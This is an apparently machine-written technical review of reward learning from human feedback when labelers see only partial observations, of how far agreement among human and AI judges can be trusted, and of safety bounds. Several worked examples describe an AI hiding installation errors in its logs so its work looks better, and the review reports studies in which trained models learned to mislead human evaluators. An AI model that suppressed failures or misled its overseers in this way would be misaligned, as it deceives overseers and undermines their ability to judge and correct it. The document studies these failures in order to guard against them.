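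Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. Labelers who see no message about CUDA think it equally likely that the AI skipped the installation (a total of 1) or hid a failure (a total of −5), so they value the log at the average, −2. A visible failure is worth −4, so hiding it makes the work look 2 points better.

| What the AI does | True expected value | Apparent expected value |
|---|---|---|
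| Installs the drivers only | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

Standard RLHF picks the last row, deceptive inflation. It would pick normal logging only if labelers thought the chance of a hidden failure was more than five-sixths whenever the log showed nothing.

But labelers' suspicion can lead the AI to choose the wrong action. If CUDA works only 10% of the time, the AI should stop after installing the drivers. Suppose labelers think there is a 90% chance of a hidden failure whenever they see no message about CUDA. Installing only the drivers then looks worth −4.4 to them, while attempting CUDA with normal logging looks worth −2.5, which is its true value. The trained AI therefore attempts CUDA, mainly to show that it isn't hiding anything.

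In the second example, the AI installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation is worth 5 points and a failed one is worth −1, and the two are equally likely. By default, the log records only failures. A verbose setting also records successes, but this takes a point off each success because people don't want to read the extra output. Compared with stopping after Python, adding NumPy gains 2 points on average with the default setting and 1.5 with the verbose one.

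If labelers think a silent log means success only 10% of the time, the default setting looks worth −0.25, and the AI switches to verbose logging. If they think it means success 90% of the time, stopping after Python looks worth 4.5, so the AI skips NumPy. No level of trust in the silent log would make the default setting look best, because stopping always produces that log and never risks a visible failure.

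### What stays open when the developer knows the beliefs

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF uses the wrong model of labelers. Suppose instead that the developer knows exactly what labelers believe on seeing each observation. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ fits all the labels if and only if

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

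The symbols have these meanings:

- **G** is the true return function, written as a list with one value for each possible course.
- **B** is the belief matrix. It has one row for each observation, containing the probabilities that the labeler gives to the courses. Multiplying B by G gives the expected returns behind the labeler's choices.
- **ker B**, the kernel of B, contains every change to the list of values that leaves all those expected returns the same.
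- **Γ** turns a reward function into a return function by adding up the rewards along each course. Its image, **im Γ**, contains every return function that some reward function can produce.
- **∩** means that G′ must belong to both sets, and **c** is a constant.

The labels stay the same when a change raises the value of some courses and lowers the value of others, if these differences cancel out under the labeler's beliefs. Requiring G′ to belong to im Γ rules out changes that no reward function could produce. The remaining changes make up the ambiguity, which, unlike potential shaping, can change which policy is best.

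Labelers who see everything know which course occurred, so no changes cancel out, and the theorem reduces to the earlier result for full observation. If each course produces one definite observation and two courses produce the same one, ker B contains nonzero changes. The ambiguity then disappears only if im Γ contains none of these changes.

### A small case worked out

As an illustration, which doesn't come from the paper, suppose that a clean install and an install with hidden errors produce the same log. Call their values x and y, and let w be the probability that labelers give to the clean install. Doing nothing has value 0, which fixes the constant. The labels show that the log is worth 4, so

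$$w\,x + (1-w)\,y = 4$$

Assume also that both values lie between 0 and 10, and that the AI's rewards can set them independently.

With w = 0.5, the two values must add up to 8, so each can be anywhere from 0 to 8. The labels fit x = 8 and y = 0 just as well as x = 0 and y = 8, so they don't help in choosing between the two installs.

With w = 0.9, the equation becomes

$$x = \frac{4 - 0.1\,y}{0.9}$$

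As y rises from 0 to 10, x falls only from 4.4 to 3.3. The labels determine the value of the clean install quite closely but do not constrain the value of hidden errors. Lowering x by 1 and raising y by 9 leaves the average unchanged, so the change (−1, 9) is in ker B.

Confident labelers give precise information about the outcome they expect and very little about the one they consider unlikely. This is bad for safety because labelers usually consider a hidden failure unlikely.

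Most people would accept the assumption that a clean install is at least as good as one with hidden errors. With w = 0.9, x then lies between 4 and 4.4, and y between 0 and 4. The assumption settles which install is better, but one with hidden errors could still be as good as a clean one or no better than doing nothing. This matters when the AI must decide whether to attempt a risky install at all. The lower limit of 0 is also an assumption. If an install with hidden errors could be worth as little as −10, the labels alone would allow any value of y from −10 to 10.

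### Does modelling beliefs help in practice?

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on their two examples with a simulated labeler. They gave both methods the labeler's exact choice probabilities and gave the second the labeler's beliefs as well. Then they found the best policy for each learned reward function.

| Setting | Standard RLHF | With beliefs modelled |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA works 50% of the time; labelers suspect a hidden failure with probability 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors |
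| CUDA works 10% of the time; labelers suspect a hidden failure with probability 0.9 | Tries CUDA with normal logging | Stops after the drivers (best policy) |
| NumPy works 50% of the time; labelers read silence as success with probability 0.9 | Stops after Python | Installs NumPy quietly (best policy) |
| NumPy works 50% of the time; labelers read silence as success with probability 0.1 | Installs NumPy with verbose logging | Installs NumPy quietly (best policy) |

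Modelling beliefs recovered the best policy in three of the four settings, while standard RLHF recovered it in none. But the researchers attribute the success in the second row to luck. Their theorem predicts that ambiguity remains in both CUDA settings, so the method could have learned a harmful reward function in that row too.

In the CUDA example, a successful install produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed error messages, so the labels determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A learned reward function can give a huge value to success with messages suppressed, as long as it lowers the value of ordinary success enough to keep the average the same. An AI trained on this function would suppress the messages, even though the developer modelled the labelers perfectly.

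The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though a silent log can mean either that NumPy installed or that the AI stopped after Python. Other courses of action supply the missing information. If the AI tries NumPy before installing Python, the log records a failure. Comparing that course with doing nothing shows how much a failure lowers the value. Labelers also see courses where Python installs and NumPy then fails. Adding the lost value back gives the value of Python alone, and the average for the silent log then gives the value of a quiet success. This works because the model assumes that a failure lowers the value by the same amount before and after Python is installed. Without that assumption, the ambiguity would return.

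Knowing the labelers' beliefs doesn't always make training safer. In another of the paper's examples, optimizing some return functions that fit the labels leads to policies even worse than one that simply looks good. Choosing a policy when the labels can't rule out such return functions is a separate problem.

### Small mistakes about beliefs

No developer will know labelers' beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about them cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns, provided that the ambiguity is zero under the true beliefs. If ρ is a sufficiently small limit on the error in the belief matrix, then

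$$\lVert \tilde G - G \rVert \;\le\; \rho \cdot \lVert G \rVert \cdot Q$$

where the bars measure the overall size of a list of values. The factor Q depends on how well the beliefs distinguish between courses, and it can be very large when they barely do.

For example, suppose a clean install and an install with hidden errors can each produce either of two logs. Labelers think there is a 50% chance that the install was clean after seeing the first log, and the developer thinks they put the chance at 60% after seeing the second. If labelers rate the logs 4 and 4.4, the developer will infer that a clean install is worth 6 and one with hidden errors is worth 2. But if labelers actually put the chance at 55% after the second log, the values are 8 and 0, so a mistake of five percentage points has halved the inferred difference. If the beliefs were 90% and 10% instead, a similar mistake about either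 of them would change the inferred values by only about a quarter of a point.

Zero ambiguity is a demanding condition, and the theorem gives no guarantee without it. The developer also needs information about labelers' beliefs from a source other than the comparisons. In the case above, a log worth 4 is compatible with every value of w, so the comparisons can't determine w. This is a milder form of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised about planners. Showing labelers more of what happened, as in an audit, would reduce the need to guess what they believe.

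### Beliefs about features

Real labelers don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of commands. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, which are general properties such as whether code contains a security flaw. Each course has a true strength for each feature, and the labeler has a belief about that strength. The same weights apply to both:

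$$\text{true value} = \sum_i (\text{true strength})_i \times (\text{weight})_i$$

$$\text{judgement} = \sum_i (\text{believed strength})_i \times (\text{weight})_i$$

The aim is to infer the weights from the judgements and then apply them to the true strengths. This could help in cases like an early robotics experiment, where people watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If the developer knew that the viewers believed the hand had grasped the ball, their approval would be good evidence that they value grasping. The developer could then reward real grasps.

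Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the judgements leave no ambiguity in the return function. A sufficient condition is that the true features of every possible course are a weighted sum of the features that labelers believed they saw. They illustrate this with a child who rates four stories. The relevant features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons:

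| Story | Features | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule-breaking 1, moral lessons 1 | −3 |
| 2 | Non-linear storytelling 1, moral lessons 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Scariness 1, moral lessons 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Non-linear storytelling 3, moral lessons 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 imply a weight of 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. The other stories then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Four ratings are enough to predict the child's opinion of any story if these are the only features that matter and their effects simply add up. If we also assume that the weights for scariness and moral lessons are exact opposites, stories 1, 2 and 4 would be enough.

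In the next example, an evaluator rates four blocks of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. The evaluator believes none of the blocks has a vulnerability, so the ratings contain no information about the weight on vulnerabilities. The ratings are even compatible with a reward function that favours vulnerabilities. Adding a fifth block, in which the evaluator does notice a vulnerability, resolves the ambiguity. The evaluator still misses the vulnerability in the other block, but this does no harm because the developer knows about the mistake.

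This result is encouraging because labelers don't need to judge every case correctly, as long as they recognise each important feature in at least one case and the developer knows what they believed in the others. The second condition is harder to meet. A developer who wrongly thought the evaluator had seen the vulnerability would interpret approval of that block as tolerance of vulnerabilities.

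### Models that only need to cover the truth

Since nobody knows exactly which features a labeler uses, Lang and Forré relax the requirement to know the true belief model. A model covers the true one if, for every set of weights in the true model, it can reproduce both the true values and the judgements. They prove that a complete covering model leads to the correct return function, even if its features are quite different from the labeler's.

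A covering model's ambiguity is at least as large as the true model's. A very flexible model is therefore more likely to cover the truth but less likely to be complete. This resembles Manski's trade-off between credible assumptions and strong conclusions.

A two-by-two grid with a button and a movable hand illustrates the trade-off. The labeler sees the scene from below, so two positions that differ only in height look the same, and the labeler cares only about whether the hand presses the button. One covering model treats every position separately but requires mirror images and rotations of the same scene to have equal rewards. This model is complete, meaning that the judgements determine the return function. If the developer drops the symmetry requirement, the model still covers the truth but is no longer complete.

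For real systems, Lang and Forré propose using foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, to represent both the true features and the labeler's beliefs about them. Covering is guaranteed if the same linear formula translates the foundation model's features into the labeler's for both the true strengths and the believed ones. They take some encouragement from research on sparse autoencoders, which linearly map a language model's internal activity to features that people can interpret.

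The proposal is preliminary, and the paper is entirely theoretical, with no experiment showing that a foundation model can cover a real person's beliefs. Even with a feature for "security flaw" inside a model, the developer would still have to predict when a particular labeler would overlook one. Completeness could also be difficult to achieve. If the possible courses vary in 10,000 independent ways, the developer needs judgements of at least 10,000 suitably different observations, unless other assumptions restrict the weights. The main analysis also assumes that labelers can give exact numerical scores, although an appendix extends parts of it to choices.

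### When the learner cannot see the state either

A related problem arises when the learning system, rather than the labeler, cannot see everything. For instance, a chatbot sees what a user types but not what the user intends or has understood. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study a system that infers the hidden state from its observations, using an imperfect model learned from data. The system then uses these inferences to fit rewards to comparisons.

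Errors in the learned model enter at every step and could accumulate. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the expected error in the system's beliefs stays bounded over time if

$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

Here κ_P measures how little the next state depends on the current one, and κ_Φ measures how similar the observations from different states are. Both lie between 0 and 1. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.5, and the expected error is at most twice the bound on the error added at each step. If κ_P drops to 0.6, α is 1 and the guarantee no longer applies.

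The resulting bound on the error in the rewards has three parts, which come from the limited number of comparisons, the imperfect model, and a mathematical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable. Collecting more comparisons shrinks the first part but not the second. These two parts correspond to sampling error and width, though here better data about the environment could reduce the second.

The condition on α excludes some of the cases that matter most for oversight. If a hidden error stays in the system until the end of the task, the states with and without it never lead to the same next state. Then κ_P = 0, and α is at least 1 whatever the observations. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the system's beliefs might still be accurate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

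## What agreement among several labelers can establish

A developer who doubts one labeler can ask others to judge the same outputs. If two labelers disagree about a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, they may both be right, or they may have made the same mistake.

### What disagreement proves

Suppose two labelers mark the same outputs acceptable or unacceptable. On each output where they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Let d be the share of outputs on which they disagree, and s the share on which both are wrong. Their error rates then satisfy

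$$e_1 + e_2 = d + 2s$$

The developer can observe d but not s. Since s can't be negative, the two labelers' error rates add up to at least d. If the labelers disagree on 30% of outputs, at least one of them is wrong at least 15% of the time. Agreement doesn't set an upper limit on the error rates, because two labelers who always agree could both be wrong every time.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses this logic to build an alarm for AI judges. The developer chooses a required accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key would let every judge reach that accuracy. With a requirement of 90%, two judges who disagree on more than 20% of yes-or-no cases set it off. There are no false alarms as long as the questions have right answers. But the alarm doesn't identify the judge at fault, and it can't detect a mistake that all the judges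 share.

The disagreement rate is more useful when combined with a cap on each labeler's error rate. Suppose each labeler is wrong on at most 5% of outputs and they disagree on 6%. If s is the share of outputs on which both are wrong, then 2s is at most 0.10 − 0.06, so s is at most 2%. If a developer keeps only the labels on which they agree, at most about 2.1% of those labels will be wrong.

### Dawid and Skene's model

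In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate labelers' error rates from the labels alone. They assumed that labelers err independently given the truth. For example, one labeler approving a bad output doesn't make another any more likely to approve it.

The idea is easiest to see if each labeler has a single error rate, the same for good and bad outputs. Labelers 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement A₁₂ satisfies

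$$2A_{12} - 1 = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$$

Three labelers give three such equations for three error rates. Suppose labelers 1 and 2 agree on 82% of outputs, and each agrees with labeler 3 on 74%. The left-hand sides are then 0.64, 0.48 and 0.48. Multiplying the two equations that contain labeler 1 and dividing by the third gives

$$(1-2e_1)^2 = \frac{0.64 \times 0.48}{0.48} = 0.64$$

so labeler 1 is wrong 10% of the time. The same steps give 10% for labeler 2 and 20% for labeler 3. The developer has learned all this without seeing a single correct answer.

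The square roots could also be negative, which would make the error rates 90%, 90% and 80%. To rule this out, the developer must assume that the labelers do better than chance. This ambiguity is another case of the mirror-image problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

In the full model, each labeler has two error rates, one for good outputs and one for bad ones. With n labelers, these rates and the true share of good outputs make 2n + 1 unknowns. The developer observes the share of outputs with each pattern of approvals and rejections. There are 2ⁿ patterns, and their shares add up to 1, so 2ⁿ − 1 of the shares are independent.

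| Labelers | Observable quantities | Unknowns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | The error rates remain uncertain |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | The data determine the error rates but can't test the model |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | The data determine the error rates and can test the model |

With three labelers, the model can usually match the data exactly whether or not its assumption is true, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the assumption. Very unusual data can still contradict it, such as two labelers who disagree more often than they would by guessing. With four labelers, the model has to match 15 quantities using only 9 unknowns, and it will often fail to do so if the labelers' errors are related.

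### A bias that every labeler shares

But some related errors pass the test. In an invented example, 60% of an AI's outputs are acceptable, 30% are faulty but look right, and 10% are visibly faulty. Four labelers judge only by appearance, and each independently misjudges it 5% of the time.

Dawid and Skene's model sorts outputs into two groups within which the labelers err independently. Here it separates outputs by whether they look right rather than whether they are right, and it fits all 15 quantities perfectly.

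| | Model's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of acceptable outputs | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy of each labeler | 95% | 68% |
| Share of bad outputs that a labeler approves | 5% | 72.5% |
| Chance that an output with four approvals is bad | Less than one in a million | One in three |

Hiring more labelers would only increase the false confidence, because under the model each additional approval multiplies the odds that an output is good by 19.

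If the labelers noticed the faults in some of the faulty outputs, a model with two groups would usually no longer fit the labels, and the developer would learn that it was wrong. But the developer still wouldn't know what the extra group contained. Outputs that half of the labelers approve could have subtle faults that the other half catch, or they could be good but unusual work that the other half reject.

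Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study a platform that already has a label and asks more judges whether they support it. They prove that, if a shared bias persists, a platform that treats the judges as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Repeating a check is useless if a wrong label favoured by the bias is as likely to pass as a correct one. Their own method allows for both explanations of the judges' support, a correct label or a shared bias, and can switch to getting a fresh label or asking an arbitrator. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, it reduced the expected loss from errors and checking costs by 4.65% on average, compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. Their proof that its decisions are optimal assumes that the platform already knows how the bias affects judgements, which is usually what a developer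 wants to find out.

### Learning reliability during training

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, adapt Dawid and Skene's approach to training a language model on comparisons. The model in training does the job of the other labelers. Let m be the probability, according to the model, that the labeler chose the better answer, and let η be the labeler's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is then

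$$w = \frac{m\,\eta}{m\,\eta + (1-m)(1-\eta)}$$

If a labeler's reliability η is 0.9, a label gets a weight of 0.97 when the model assigns it an 80% probability of being right, and 0.32 when the model assigns it only 5%. When the weight is below one half, training pushes the model toward the answer that the labeler rejected. The method then updates the labeler's reliability to the average weight of their labels and repeats the process.

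On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 labelers, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.7% to 41.1%. This gain is useful, but it could reflect a bias that the labelers share with the AI judge that decided the wins.

Cao and colleagues prove that their method finds each labeler's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences, which is much of what training is supposed to achieve. They also added artificial errors to a dataset, treating GPT-4o's labels as the truth, and the method's estimates closely tracked the true reliabilities. But if most labelers share a bias, such as favouring flattery, the model will learn it too, and the method will then rate the labelers who resist it as less reliable. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust wrong labels.

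### Bounds for models trained on weak labels

Weak labels are cheap guesses at the right answer, from sources such as keyword rules, crowdworkers or other AI models. Developers often train a classifier on them but have no correct labels to measure its accuracy. They can observe how the weak labels relate to the inputs, and they can use a label model, such as Dawid and Skene's, to estimate how the weak labels relate to the truth. To combine these two relationships, developers often assume that an input contains no information about the truth beyond what is in its weak labels.

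Polo, Maity and colleagues (2023), in *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification*, drop that independence assumption. They use Fréchet bounds, which limit how much two properties can overlap when we know only how common each one is. As an illustration, take all the outputs with one particular combination of weak labels. Suppose 80% of them are really acceptable and the classifier accepts 70%. If everything it accepts is acceptable, it is right about 90% of these outputs. If it accepts all the unacceptable ones, it is right about only 50%. The independence assumption would give 62%. In general, if a share α is acceptable and the classifier accepts a share β,

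$$|\alpha+\beta-1| \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; 1-|\alpha-\beta|$$

Averaging these bounds over every combination of weak labels gives the bounds for the whole dataset. They are narrow when the weak labels nearly determine the answer. If α is 1, for example, both bounds equal β.

The width of the bounds varied a lot in the experiments. For a classifier that sorts news into four topics, the bounds were 42% and 90%, and the real accuracy was 76%. For a task with nine categories, they were 36% and 70%, and the real accuracy was 56%. The bounds were much narrower for detecting spam in YouTube comments, where adding informative weak labels narrowed them and adding random ones made little difference. The bounds can also help a developer choose between classifiers. On two video datasets, choosing the classifier with the best lower bound worked better than testing them on 100 correctly labeled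 examples, although on three text datasets there was little difference.

These bounds still depend on the label model. Polo and colleagues prove that a small error in the model shifts the bounds by at most a proportional amount, but bias shared among labelers can make the error large. With the four labelers who judge by appearance, the method would bound how well a classifier predicts what looks right. A developer would need some trustworthy labels to learn how the weak labels relate to the truth.

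### Randomly assigned reviewers

A developer can compare labelers even if they judge different outputs. If the developer assigns outputs at random, each labeler's sample has the same share of acceptable outputs, apart from sampling error. If one labeler then approves 90% and another 70%, their error rates must add up to at least 20%.

Random assignment also helps when a reviewer's decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants one, and a company may learn whether AI-written code works only if a reviewer accepts it. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) treats the assigned reviewer as an instrument, meaning something that affects which outcomes we see but not the outcomes themselves. Besides random assignment, this approach requires reviewers to differ in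 how they decide.

Judgements are missing for the code that a reviewer rejects, so the earlier bounds give a range for each reviewer. The true share of working code must lie within all of these ranges, as in the example of the three clinicians. Here, random assignment justifies assuming that the reviewers' cases are alike.

In an invented example, two reviewers judge the same code. Reviewer 1 accepts 90% of it, made up of 80 percentage points that work and 10 that fail. The share of all the code that works is therefore between 80% and 90%, depending on how much of the rejected code works. Reviewer 2 accepts 83%, made up of 70 points that work and 13 that fail, which puts the share between 70% and 87%. Both ranges must contain the true share, so it is between 80% and 87%. Chen, Li and Mao prove that bounds of this kind are sharp, meaning that the same data and assumptions cannot give narrower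 ones.

An exact answer requires a further condition. Allowing for the information on record, differences in what reviewers accept must be unrelated to whether the code works. The extra code that a lenient reviewer accepts then works as often as code in general. With two reviewers, the true share is

$$p = \frac{\text{difference in the share accepted and working}}{\text{difference in the share accepted}}$$

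If a stricter reviewer accepted 60% of the code, including 54 percentage points that worked, comparing that reviewer with reviewer 1 would give 0.26/0.30, or about 87%. For reviewers 1 and 2, the formula gives 0.10/0.07, or 143%, which is impossible for a share, so the condition must be false for them. Reviewer 2 accepts less code than reviewer 1 but more faulty code, and so is less skilled as well as stricter.

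Chen, Li and Mao consider the condition too strong for many applications. They tested both approaches on 10,459 loan records with ten simulated loan officers. Classifiers trained to do well in the worst case within the bounds were more accurate than those trained on the exact formula, even in simulations where the condition held. Chen, Li and Mao suggest that this is because the ratio is hard to estimate reliably. Both approaches deal with missing outcomes and treat observed outcomes as correct, so accepted code with a fault that nobody notices counts as working.

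### Do AI judges add independent evidence?

AI judges are cheap enough for a developer to use many of them, but their errors are often correlated. A common summary is the effective size of a panel. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel contains about as much statistical information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. When ρ is positive, this number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges the developer adds.

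Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges built from five small open-weight models, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93% on a set of preference pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies helped little, since leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 between three versions of Gemini. Adding the weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. But a larger effective size doesn't guarantee better verdicts. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of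 GPT, Claude and Grok.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine older models on whether one sentence follows from another. On one dataset, all nine gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Dawid and Skene's method got 70.7% of the answers right, slightly worse than a simple majority vote at 72.0%, but it did slightly better than the majority vote on a second dataset. Differences in question difficulty explained at most about a third of the panels' shortfall.

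A different design doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers. On a sample of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50% agreement. Some of these answers may not be real errors, since the human raters may have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out.

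AI judges' errors seem to correlate more with one another's than with people's. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to spot synthetic images presented as legal evidence. The correlation between whether one model was right and whether another was ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, but between a model and a person it was only 0.26 to 0.34. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a similar finding from 2,133 medical cases, in which AI models' errors differed more from doctors' errors than from one another's. Adding an AI judge to a human panel may therefore provide more new evidence than adding another AI to an AI panel. But neither task involved judging an AI's work, and the correlation between people and AI judges could be higher where both like a confident or flattering answer.

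AI judges may also share errors with the AI they are judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), AI judges agreed with human graders about as often as the graders agreed with each other. Yet two of the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and both accepted 9% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected.

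Many of these studies use human verdicts as the correct answers (in Kohli's case, the majority view of 100 people), so they can't reveal mistakes that AI judges share with most people. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find errors that judges share, but they warn that a systematic bias in those examples could distort the result.

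## What the width of a bound means for a safety guarantee

A developer who has bounded the share of acceptable outputs still has to decide whether the AI is safe enough to release. Here, a guarantee is a claim that holds for every value in the identified set. If the developer requires at least 85% of outputs to be acceptable, a range of 86% to 100% guarantees this, but a range of 84% to 86% does not, even though it is one-seventh as wide.

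If answer A is better than answer B by somewhere between 0.1 and 10 units, the AI should give answer A whatever the true figure is, so the wide range is harmless. But even a narrow range can be useless for a safety guarantee. Suppose between 0 and 0.1% of an agent's actions are dangerous, and the developer can accept at most one in 10,000. The upper end of the range is ten times that limit.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that if the best answer leads by a clear margin under every candidate reward function, the expected loss from choosing a worse one shrinks exponentially as training data accumulate. The AI can therefore learn which answer to choose long before it has enough data to rank the others. But the theorem assumes that the labels follow the true rewards, so it covers error from limited data but not from biased labels.

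### Measuring the loss for a particular use

Lazzati and Metelli, in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much an identified set matters for a given purpose. They treat each piece of feedback as a constraint, and the feasible set R contains the reward functions that satisfy all of them. The loss L(r, x) is what the developer would lose by choosing x if r were the true reward function.

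The loss depends on what the developer will use x for. If the developer wants a good policy, x is a policy, and the loss is how far its return falls short of the best possible return. If the developer wants to know how much better one policy is than another, x is a number, and the loss is its distance from the true difference.

According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and act as if it were true. They instead recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss. The loss that remains is

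$$I = \min_{x}\;\max_{r \in R}\; L(r, x)$$

The paper illustrates this with a small driving game. Alice attaches a value to each kind of object on a three-lane road. The developer wants to know how much she prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. The feedback consists of one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of complete drives.

These six pieces of feedback are consistent with any difference between −0.62 and 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most half the width, or 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward function could be wrong by as much as the full width, 1.64. The true difference is 0.39, so the robust estimate is off by 0.19.

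The interval includes negative differences, which would mean that Alice prefers to steer left, so neither the interval nor the positive estimate shows which policy she prefers. If the developer had to pick a policy anyway, steering right could lose at most 0.62 and steering left at most 1.02. The feedback is therefore somewhat more useful for choosing a policy than for estimating the difference.

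Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with finite data, their algorithm's loss is very probably at most I + ε, where ε is the part that more recordings of the policies' behaviour can reduce. They say that if I is too large and no further feedback is available, the developer must accept something weaker than a worst-case guarantee.

### Rare cases behind a good average

An error cap still allows the errors to collect in one slice, meaning a group of similar cases that makes up a share s of all outputs. The slice cannot contain more wrong labels than the whole dataset does, and the cap limits those to a share c of all outputs. Dividing by the size of the slice gives

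$$\text{error rate within the slice} \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; \frac{c}{s}\right)$$

With c = 0.05, up to 25% of the labels could be wrong in a slice containing 20% of the outputs, and all of them could be wrong in a slice containing 2%. Among 10,000 outputs, for example, the cap allows 500 wrong labels. If 200 of those outputs recommend a dose of medicine, all 200 of their labels could be wrong. The cap would therefore guarantee nothing about the doses, even if labelers approved every one.

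Errors concentrate like this in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that score an AI's answers during training. One checker rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Rejecting good answers is usually less dangerous than approving bad ones, but an overall cap on errors doesn't prevent wrong approvals from clustering too.

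A separate cap for each slice solves the problem only for the slices that somebody has defined, and it requires evidence about labelers' accuracy in each one.

### When training changes the mix of cases

Training makes some cases more common than they were in the labelled data. Let e(x) be the chance that labelers wrongly approve case x. Let P(x) be how often x occurred in the labelled data, and P′(x) how often it occurs under the trained policy. If no case becomes more than C times as common, then

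$$\sum_x P'(x)\,e(x) \;\le\; C \sum_x P(x)\,e(x) \;\le\; C\,c$$

A 5% cap therefore allows up to 20% of cases to be wrongly approved when C = 4. When C = 20, the bound is 100%, which gives the developer no information.

For one common method, C is easy to find. Best-of-N selection draws N answers from the original model and returns the one with the highest reward. The formula that Shapira and colleagues derive for this method implies that no answer becomes more than N times as likely. With N = 16, the bound is 80%. The exact worst case is a little better. If wrongly approved answers make up 5% of the candidates and always score highest, the method returns one whenever at least one appears among the 16, which happens with probability

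$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$$

C can be much larger in RLHF. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy, the ideal trained policy multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential function of its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If k is the strength of the optimisation and the rewards span a range of width R, C can be as large as e^{kR}, or about 20 when kR = 3.

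Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a bound that depends on the policy's overall drift instead of the largest change for any answer. They measure drift by the KL divergence, the quantity that the usual penalty limits. If h is the size of the reward model's error on an answer, then for any λ > 0,

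$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[h] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\mathrm{KL} + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[e^{\lambda h}\right]\right)$$

Suppose h is 1 for answers that labelers wrongly approve and 0 for all others, and the original rate of such answers is 5%. With the best choice of λ, the bound is about 17% for a divergence of 0.1 and 56% for a divergence of 1.

These are upper limits, and the rate can also fall if the reward model scores bad answers low. But Liu and colleagues explain why a developer shouldn't rely on this. Even if a reward model is accurate on average, optimisation can concentrate on the answers the model overrates most. A trained AI may also produce answers that never appeared in the labelled data, in which case no finite C exists.

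### Labelers' errors can grow during training

The best-known evidence on human judges comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which people judged a language model's work from before and after its training. In one task, evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after reading the model's argument for one of them. In the other, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

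| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

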